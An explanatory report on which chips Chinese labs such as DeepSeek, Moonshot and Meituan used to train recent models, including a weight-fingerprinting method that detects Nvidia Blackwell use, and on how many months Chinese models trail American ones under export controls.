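| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell | Fairly strong: traces in the model, a named US official, unnamed sources |
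| MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash (2026) | Nvidia Blackwell | Moderate: traces in the models only |
| LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) | Chinese chips | Moderate: the company's account, which is technically plausible |
| GLM-Image (early 2026, a small model) | Chinese chips | Moderate: the company's statement |
| DeepSeek V5 (unreleased) | Huawei Ascend | Weak: unnamed sources |

### DeepSeek V3 and the $6 million

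DeepSeek wrote in a December 2024 technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all 2,048 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and this estimate is the source of the widely quoted "$6 million".

The $6 million figure is the price of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek said in the same report that it left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying hardware, which would be about $50 million for 2,048 chips at $25,000 each. Cunningham thinks a final run may use a fifth or less of all the computing power used to develop a large model. If that was true of V3, the whole project took at least 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at the same rent. The $6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another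 developer's final run, but not with another company's research budget.

The total number of chips DeepSeek had is a separate dispute. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, though outsiders have had no good way to check this. The estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's report, since a company with 50,000 chips could use 4% of them for one training run. The H100s matter most for export controls because Nvidia could not lawfully sell them to China.

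### How a model can reveal its chips

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, reported that six models from four Chinese companies carry a numerical mark of Blackwell chips. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) names them as DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies carry the mark of the Hopper generation.

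The mark dates from just before training, when software fills the model's parameters, or weights, with random-looking numbers. The generator of these numbers always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, splits the job among many workers on the chip, and where each random number goes depends on how many workers there are. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example. One worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, but puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do.

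The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training overwrites nearly all the starting numbers, but a model's vocabulary often includes symbols that never appear in its training text, and the rows of numbers for those symbols can stay unchanged.

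DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then tested the best combinations on weights he had kept out of the search. He calculated that, with so many attempts, the best match from luck alone would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The weakest match among the six models was 49 standard deviations above chance.

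He also ran the software on real chips. The Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) gives the fullest results. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 rows from V4-Flash exactly. Another 16 rows came close, and training had partly changed the other 8. An H100 produced no such matches. For V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving numbers, but a B300 could not. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3.

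DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosure every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). The H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same mark, so the method supports DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on Hopper chips but can't show whether they were lawful H800s or banned H100s.

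### How else the mark could arise

DePue found that one other kind of chip, AMD's MI300X, could leave the same mark as a Blackwell if only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units were switched on. He ruled this out for V4-Flash from other details of the numbers, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Training on the MI300X would not clear the developers of using restricted chips anyway, because it is also restricted.

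A larger uncertainty is that a developer could generate a model's starting numbers on a Blackwell and then train the model on other chips. According to DePue's report, the mark "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwells did the training. Claburn, in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, quotes a stronger claim from the report, that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models". The cautious version is more accurate, although a developer that planned to pre-train on Huawei's Ascends would have little reason to create the starting numbers on a Blackwell.

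Developers sometimes train a model on different chips over its lifetime. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights with the Hopper mark, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. In such a case, the mark on most of the weights shows only which chips the developer used first.

The mark also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese labs can "only rent or smuggle" Blackwells. The labs could also have used the Blackwells that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries reportedly bought openly before the May 2026 guidance. Fernholz similarly points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that chips could be in an offshore data centre without anyone having broken the law.

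Outside checks are still limited. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that DePue had senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic check the results, but did not name them. He published his code, but as of mid-November it included data for only five sets of weights and lacked V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. No outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. The statistical margins are so large that luck is unlikely to explain the results. A mistake in the method is still possible, but the 24 models with known hardware make it less likely.

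DePue also estimated how many chips the final training runs needed, assuming that the chips that created the starting numbers also did the training. He got about 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for five runs together, with the two largest lasting two to three months. He says he is not confident in these numbers, because they depend on how much text the developers used and how efficiently they ran the chips. Cunningham's estimate that a run of K3's size would take five days on 50,000 GB300s gives some support, since that equals 250,000 chip-days, or about 56 days on 4,500 chips. But both calculations include a guess about Moonshot's training data, which the company has not disclosed.

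At 2.5 H100e each, 12,000 Blackwells come to about 30,000 H100e. That is under 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips and under 3% of ChinaTalk's figure for rented ones. Either smuggling or renting could have supplied the chips for all of these runs, so we can't tell from the national totals which one did. Because pre-training a leading model takes such a small share of the smuggled chips, authorities could stop most smuggling and still miss enough chips to train one.

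### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said V4 would run on its Ascend 950 systems, and according to a later Reuters report, Ascend chips did some of the training. This is the main evidence for the view that V4 was built on Chinese hardware. Cunningham points out that Huawei did not say which stage of training it meant, so Nvidia chips could still have been used for all the pre-training.

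The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascends, failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. In December 2025, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells for its next model, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

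The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* gives more detail from the same report, which drew on six unnamed people. They said suppliers lawfully installed thousands of chips in South-East Asian data centres, where Nvidia or its partners tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. DeepSeek had a reason to want Blackwells besides their speed, because the chips have special circuits for sparse attention, a technique the company uses to reduce how much of a long text its model examines at each step.

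Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" and called such smuggling far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. In the Supermicro case, which began three months later, prosecutors describe a fairly similar scheme of staged warehouses and repacked servers. The case makes the method believable but doesn't connect DeepSeek to it.

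In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how Washington knew or how DeepSeek had got them. DeepSeek has advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, which fits the location but is weak evidence that it trained on Blackwells, because the region also has one of Huawei's largest clusters of AI chips.

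The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used American chips, but DePue's analysis suggests that some remain. His evidence is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the official or The Information's sources, since anyone can download the weights and test them.

The analysis fits only part of The Information's account, though, which reported that the smugglers used eight-chip servers because they are easier to move than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. Those servers normally hold B200s or B300s, which match V4-Flash, but the larger V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. DeepSeek may also have obtained some of the large racks or rented them abroad, or the unnamed sources may have known about only one of several supplies.

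Number formats are another reason to doubt that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's 910C does not support. Huawei's 950 series does, but Huawei had scheduled the first of those chips for early 2026, when V4 was already close to release. DeepSeek could have trained in 16-bit numbers on the older chips, but each weight would then have needed twice as much memory.

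### The leaked remarks about 16,000 Huawei chips

According to a transcript that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, equated the company's 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 Blackwells during about four hours of questions from investors. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the private discussion had become public. His reaction suggests that the transcript is largely genuine, but individual lines may still be inaccurate.

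Cunningham calculates that such a fleet would fill about 42 of Huawei's 384-chip systems and draw about 23 megawatts. After allowing for delays and uneven demand, he estimates that it could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it ran mostly V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if it ran V4-Pro. He puts DeepSeek's current demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. The fleet is therefore about the right size to serve DeepSeek's paying customers, and could run some post-training at the same time.

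Post-training suits such a fleet because separate groups of chips can generate trial answers independently, so weak connections between them and occasional failures matter less than in pre-training. Post-training can also improve a model greatly. DeepSeek said the version of V4-Flash it released at the end of July clearly beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests, although the company had changed only the post-training.

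The same 16,000 chips might have pre-trained V4, but slowly. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 in large training runs, they would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. If V4-Pro needed 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, as DePue estimates, the Ascends would have needed roughly three to six months, during which they could not have served customers. Liang's remarks and DePue's analysis are consistent if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and now uses Huawei's for much of the later work.

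### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to train. Soon afterwards, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Renting the chips in Thailand would probably have been lawful at the time, but buying the servers probably would not.

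Kratsios is a better source than an unnamed official because he has to answer for the claim, but he cited American intelligence and published no evidence.

In a third arrangement, Moonshot used Nvidia Blackwell chips inside China that belonged to two Chinese companies, according to The Information's sources, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The sources said neither company had enough chips on its own, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across data centres. That would have been difficult, because links between buildings are slower than links within one.

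K3's mark fits Kratsios's account better because it matches the GB200 or GB300, not the B200 or B300 normally used in eight-chip servers. But both accounts could be partly right. Moonshot might have begun the run on GB300s in Thailand and used the Chinese servers for later stages or smaller experiments. There is strong evidence that K3 started on a Blackwell, but only thin and inconsistent evidence of where Moonshot got its chips.

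Moonshot reportedly serves K3's users with H20s and recommends at least 64 of them to run the model. This split between training and serving resembles DeepSeek's, except that Moonshot's weaker chips come from Nvidia instead of Huawei.

### LongCat 2.0

Meituan disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses an average of about 48 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion operations, or 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about a third as many operations.

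Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series, which all have more than 100 gigabytes. Cunningham thinks the most likely candidate is the older Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or a similar Chinese chip.

If so, he estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or a little over a month on 50,000 chips. V3 took about 116,000 chip-days. LongCat needed about 15 times as much chip time for three times as much computation, so each Chinese chip did about a fifth as much work per day as an H800. The estimate relies on the efficiency Huawei reported for a different training run, because Meituan has not disclosed the run's length, its efficiency or the time it lost to faults.

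Meituan's engineers adapted the model and the cluster to weak chips. They used sparse attention and stored common token patterns in a large lookup block, which replaces some arithmetic with memory. They also grouped the machines into units of up to 48 with fast internal links. They say this grouping raised pre-training throughput by about 30%, and that the run finished without going back to an earlier saved state.

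Cunningham finds this account feasible and consistent, but nobody outside Meituan can verify it. Meituan also has something to gain from announcing a success with domestic chips while Beijing is pressing companies to buy them. Still, the details it gave fit together in ways that would be hard to invent. For example, the memory limit matches a chip that Huawei has sold in large numbers.

LongCat shows that Chinese chips can probably complete a very large pre-training run, but it doesn't show that they can produce a leading model. Independent tests put it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the best American systems. The chips may not be the reason for this gap, because Meituan is less experienced than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and K3 used about twice as much computation as LongCat.

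### Z.ai and the job advertisements

Z.ai, a Beijing start-up formerly called Zhipu, has used Chinese chips for some of its training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site in May 2026. Z.ai was the only notable developer it found that had disclosed training on Ascends. Others may have used them too, since many developers disclose nothing and the audit came before Meituan's announcement.

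Z.ai's clearest example is GLM-Image, an image generator that it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest models, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). The newest Z.ai model in DePue's survey carries the mark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, as do the newest models he examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Z.ai therefore seems to have used Chinese chips for a small model but began training at least one recent language model on Nvidia's.

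Wu and her co-authors at Epoch AI read job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, because companies have to tell applicants which tools they will use. ByteDance wanted an engineer who could use Nvidia's CUDA to speed up its main system for running language models. In another advertisement, it gave priority to people who knew Ascend or Cambricon chips. ByteDance evidently uses Nvidia chips for inference and is at least exploring alternatives.

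From this and other evidence, Wu and colleagues make a "best guess" that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. The advertisements support only part of that, because they show which skills a company wants but not how many chips of each kind it has. The researchers also found nothing in them about renting foreign computing power. The finding about pre-training is more convincing because it agrees with the marks in the models. It also fits an older pattern. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips.

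### DeepSeek V5

DeepSeek may soon break the pattern. A November 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who say DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips. The Information had reported the plan earlier. The Journal's sources treat the outcome as open, saying success would show that Chinese chips can handle frontier training.

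They do not say whether the training includes all of the pre-training, which was also unclear for V4. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Since mid-November, the company has limited its chatbot, including the length of the documents it will read, reportedly to free computing power for training. This fits their account, because if DeepSeek serves its users mainly on Ascends, as Liang's remarks suggest, the chips it moved to training were probably Huawei's.

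## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

In 2026 the best Chinese models have scored about as well on broad sets of tests as the best American models did four to eight months earlier. The gap reached 14 months in early 2024 and was about five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has probably widened since then, because American companies have released much stronger models. Published estimates for 2026 range from about one month to nine, mostly because they are based on different tests.

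### How to count the months

Researchers find the last day when the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does now. The gap is the time since that day. This requires a single scale for comparing models that were given different tests.

Epoch AI measures the ability of AI models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a statistical model gives each test a difficulty, which is the ability an AI model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. In the standard form of such models, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))). The calculation then finds the ability that best predicts all of an AI model's actual scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, and the highest ECI has risen by about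 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day since 2023, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

A gap measured this way grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3 was about five months behind at release. If no Chinese model had passed it since, the gap would have reached nine or ten months by early December. Headlines tend to appear when a strong Chinese model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest.

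### The latest readings

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is roughly a comparison of the two countries. The four-month figure counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for statistical error. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

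Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind. But K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159, so the lenient rule could put it level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind in overall capability, according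 to the Russian business site Inc. Russia. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the four-month one covers only cyber tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found that the gap was shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July 2026 that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

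Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached on cyber tasks six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence", apparently referring to this result, but Barry measured only cyber skills.

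80,000 Hours said in late 2026 that Chinese models were six and a half months behind across "dozens of AI tests", but gave no source. The description fits Epoch AI's index. The figure is close to the six months under the strict rule and to Barry's cyber result, but matches neither. It is probably a rough summary rather than a new measurement.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Months behind |
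|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Inc. Russia, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4-Pro and leading American models | April 2026 | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber only | June 2026 | about 4 |
| NDTV, on the British institute | leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
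| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, source not given | late 2026 | 6.5 |

### Kimi K3, near the top and five months behind

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5, on 12. Within hours of its release, K3 also became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a site that ranks AI models.

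The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into its Intelligence Index, a weighted average with fixed weights. K3 came third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 days and seven days old. Using this index, scaling01 calculates that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

Both sets of tests favour K3's strengths. Of Moonshot's 35 tests, 24 measured vision or performance on agent tasks, and none covered cyber skills, very long documents or advanced mathematics. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

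K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. From this and other results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out. The gap is 6.1 months when estimated from lines fitted to all the leading models of each country.

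Before those results were available, scaling01 had used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3. K3's ECI of 155.5 is 2.8 points lower, a difference that equals more than two months of American progress. This suggests that the Artificial Analysis index overstates K3's ability, but the evidence is weak because the difference is within the prediction's margin of error.

The gap also looks longer when measured by how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, has an ECI of about 161. If Chinese models keep improving at their recent pace, they will reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. Moonshot and Z.ai have been improving faster than the overall Chinese trend, and at their own pace either would reach it at the end of December 2026, a little under nine months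 after Mythos. These are extrapolations from a few data points, but they show that Chinese developers can match the American models of five months ago and still need much longer than five months to match the current best one.

American models soon pulled further ahead. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month it scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta as well. These scores aren't directly comparable with K3's in July, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since then. But K3 had been third in the world, and four months later its successor was behind models from all the main American developers.

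### Why the measures disagree

The largest known distortion comes from public tests, because developers can train on similar questions, perhaps without meaning to. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of a four-month gap is probably too low.

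Chinese companies don't seem to exaggerate their results more than American ones. The research project SPAR (2026) compared 194 developer-published scores with independent results and found that the developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the countries. This doesn't conflict with Tveit Ihle's finding, because a model that has practised on public questions will also score higher when an independent tester reruns them.

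The gap is larger on harder tasks. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 13 on long programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26, while on tests of working in a computer terminal they scored 81 and 85.

The smallest gap in the headlines, 3%, is a difference in test scores and can't be converted into months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on a test collection called LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's model got 83.4. When both scores are this high, the percentage gap can understate how much more often one model fails. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

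Another reason Epoch AI thinks its figures are too low is that American companies don't always release their best models. An unreleased model changes the usual measure only if it reached the Chinese model's score before any released model did. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting it from that date would raise the low end of K3's range only from 4.4 months to 4.7. But it would add the full six weeks to the time China needs to catch up with Mythos, a measure that matters more to people worried about what the strongest models can do.

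Test scores also don't show what it costs to run a model. K3 is probably larger than Opus 4.8 and reasons less efficiently than American models, according to scaling01. American companies disclose little about their models' sizes, so this comparison is partly guesswork. Chinese models are usually much cheaper for customers. GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much as Fable 5, and CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper to use than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Low prices don't prove low costs, since the companies behind China's more than 1,100 language models are in a price war, and Bloomberg Intelligence says the industry may lose money until 2030.

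A model can be useful long before it catches up with the best ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. Measured by useful work, Chinese models made their biggest advance in mid-2026, although the number of months they trailed American models had changed little.

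The gap in months between Chinese and American models also doesn't measure how much work each country's models do, or how much they could do with the available chips. A developer needs only a few copies of a model to run a test, but a popular service may need thousands working at once. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

### Has the gap widened or narrowed since 2023?

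The gap narrowed from 14 months in early 2024 to about five in mid-2026. Figures from the British institute and Bloomberg Intelligence also show it narrowing over the last part of that period. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that evaluations kept finding Chinese models behind while commentators kept saying China was "catching up". Until July 2026 both descriptions were accurate, because Chinese models were behind but gaining.

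American progress has sped up, so a gap of the same number of months now means that Chinese models are further behind in ability. Epoch AI finds that the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about six ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the best reasoning models. A seven-month gap equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about eight at the faster rate.

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models averaged eight points from January to May 2026. When K3 came out in July, it was about 4.5 points behind Fable 5, which scored 160. Fable 5.2 is 18.5 points above K3, or more than 15 months of progress at the recent American rate. That overstates the present gap between the countries, because K3.1 Pro is newer than K3 and probably better. But K3.1 Pro would have to score about 170 to bring the gap back to 4.5 points, and its low score on the Artificial Analysis index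 makes that unlikely.

In late November, Tom's Hardware put the gap at up to nine months. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had estimated three to six months for open-weight models. The nine-month figure is partly a forecast that assumes Chinese developers will keep losing access to rented chips and to American models' outputs, which they are widely believed to use for training.

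## Is a shortage of chips what holds Chinese AI back?

A shortage of good chips slows Chinese developers, but by less than the size of the shortage would suggest. If computing power alone determined how good a model is, a country with a tenth of America's would be about a year and a half behind. On most tests, the best Chinese models are about six months behind. The disagreement over whether the controls work is largely about why the actual gap is smaller.

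### The main views and who holds them

The Institute for Progress, CNAS and Feith think the controls are constraining Chinese AI and Washington should tighten them. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate in June 2026 that China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy, but that computing power will probably decide the AI contest. He sees Chinese companies' complaints about shortages and the effort put into smuggling as "signs of a policy that is biting". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in April 2026 that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western chipmaking machines, rented chips, imported memory and copied model capabilities.

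Feith and the committee were both asking Congress to pass new export control bills. Both argue that the controls work but leak, which makes such bills easiest to justify. CNAS and the Institute for Progress have recommended controls, so they too would be embarrassed if the controls clearly failed.

Erich Grunewald's estimates support a view in between, that some chips get past the controls but the controls still limit China's computing power. He found smuggling on a large scale, yet the computing power he expected China to acquire in 2026 is under 5% of what the Institute for Progress expected American companies to make. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reaches a similar position by looking at the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the other side's access to technology but did not prevent it. The think tank therefore advises policymakers to try to slow China but not expect to stop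 it.

Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Chinese technology is "nanoseconds behind". This is hard to defend as a claim about chip supply, since Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. A ChinaTalk commenter defending Huang made a more plausible claim, that Chinese companies will be able to build models about as useful as Western ones without American technology. Huang talks to the heads of the major AI companies and knows the supply chain better than most of his critics. But his company has lost most of a market he valued at $50 billion, so he has a financial interest in arguing that the controls do not slow China.

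China has enough electricity to run systems that link many weak Huawei chips, which take much more power than systems with fewer Nvidia chips. Some people cite this as a reason to doubt that chips are the limit. But electricity only makes up for inefficient chips if there are enough of them, and Huawei says it cannot meet demand.

China AI Dispatch asks whether computing power was "ever the binding constraint". It mainly cites the official figure of 1,882 exaflops, which is unremarkable once converted to H100e, and the nine Chinese companies that released models at or near the frontier in April 2026. But Will DePue estimates that five large Chinese training runs together needed only about 12,000 Blackwells. The releases therefore show that each company could get a few thousand suitable chips for a while, not that any of them had as many as it wanted.

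Cunningham, writing for Tech Buzz China, thinks the controls raise costs, cause delays and increasingly affect how Chinese developers design models and clusters, but no longer determine whether they can build them. The House committee similarly says that chip constraints have not stopped Chinese progress on models but have "shaped it". However, the committee thinks tighter rules would be effective, while Cunningham thinks China is approaching practical self-sufficiency, though with a substantial loss of efficiency.

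### From a tenfold shortage to a gap in months

People in the field often assume that the computation used to train the best American models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the Americans' computing power could train today what the Americans could train about 17 months ago, when they had a tenth of what they have now (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years).

The table repeats the calculation for other shortfalls. The right-hand column assumes that training runs grow only as fast as worldwide chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year.

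| China's shortfall | Months behind at fivefold growth | Months behind at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 9 |
| 6 times | 13 | 23 |
| 10 times | 17 | 30 |
| 16 times | 21 | 36 |

Slower growth in computing power would make the small gap harder to explain, because the same difference in computing power would then correspond to a longer lag. At fivefold growth a year, a six-month lag corresponds to a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so Chinese developers perform as if they had a little under half the Americans' computing power for training. If the difference is really tenfold, other advantages must make up a factor of about 4.5 (10 divided by 2.2). On private tests, where Chinese models trail by eight to ten months, a factor of about 3 is enough.

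Part of that factor probably comes from starting with the wrong ratio. The ratio of ten compares the two countries' computing power, but a single company trains each model, using chips it reserves for two or three months. America's computing power is split among several rival developers and also has to serve hundreds of millions of users. The quality of the best model depends on the size of the largest training runs and of the experiments behind them, and American companies no longer disclose either.

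A training run for a leading Chinese model uses a tiny share of the country's computing power. DePue's rough estimate for Kimi K3 is 4,500 Blackwells, about 0.3% of the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks China can use to train its most advanced models. If a few developers get the best chips, their models can stay close to the frontier even while other developers don't have enough.

The shortage leaves room for a few large training runs, but the companies that would make best use of the chips do not always hold them. DeepSeek had a large stock of Nvidia chips from before the bans, and Meituan gathered 50,000 Chinese chips. But Moonshot, which made the strongest Chinese model of last summer, mostly rents its chips and reportedly had to combine servers from two other companies. The largest known rented clusters serve ByteDance.

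### Models that need less computation

Most large Chinese models now use a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, so training takes about 1/27 as much arithmetic as it would if the model used all its parameters for every token.

Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it used as much training text as Meituan's LongCat. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run. Many people still use that threshold as shorthand for a frontier model, but K3 shows that it has become misleading.

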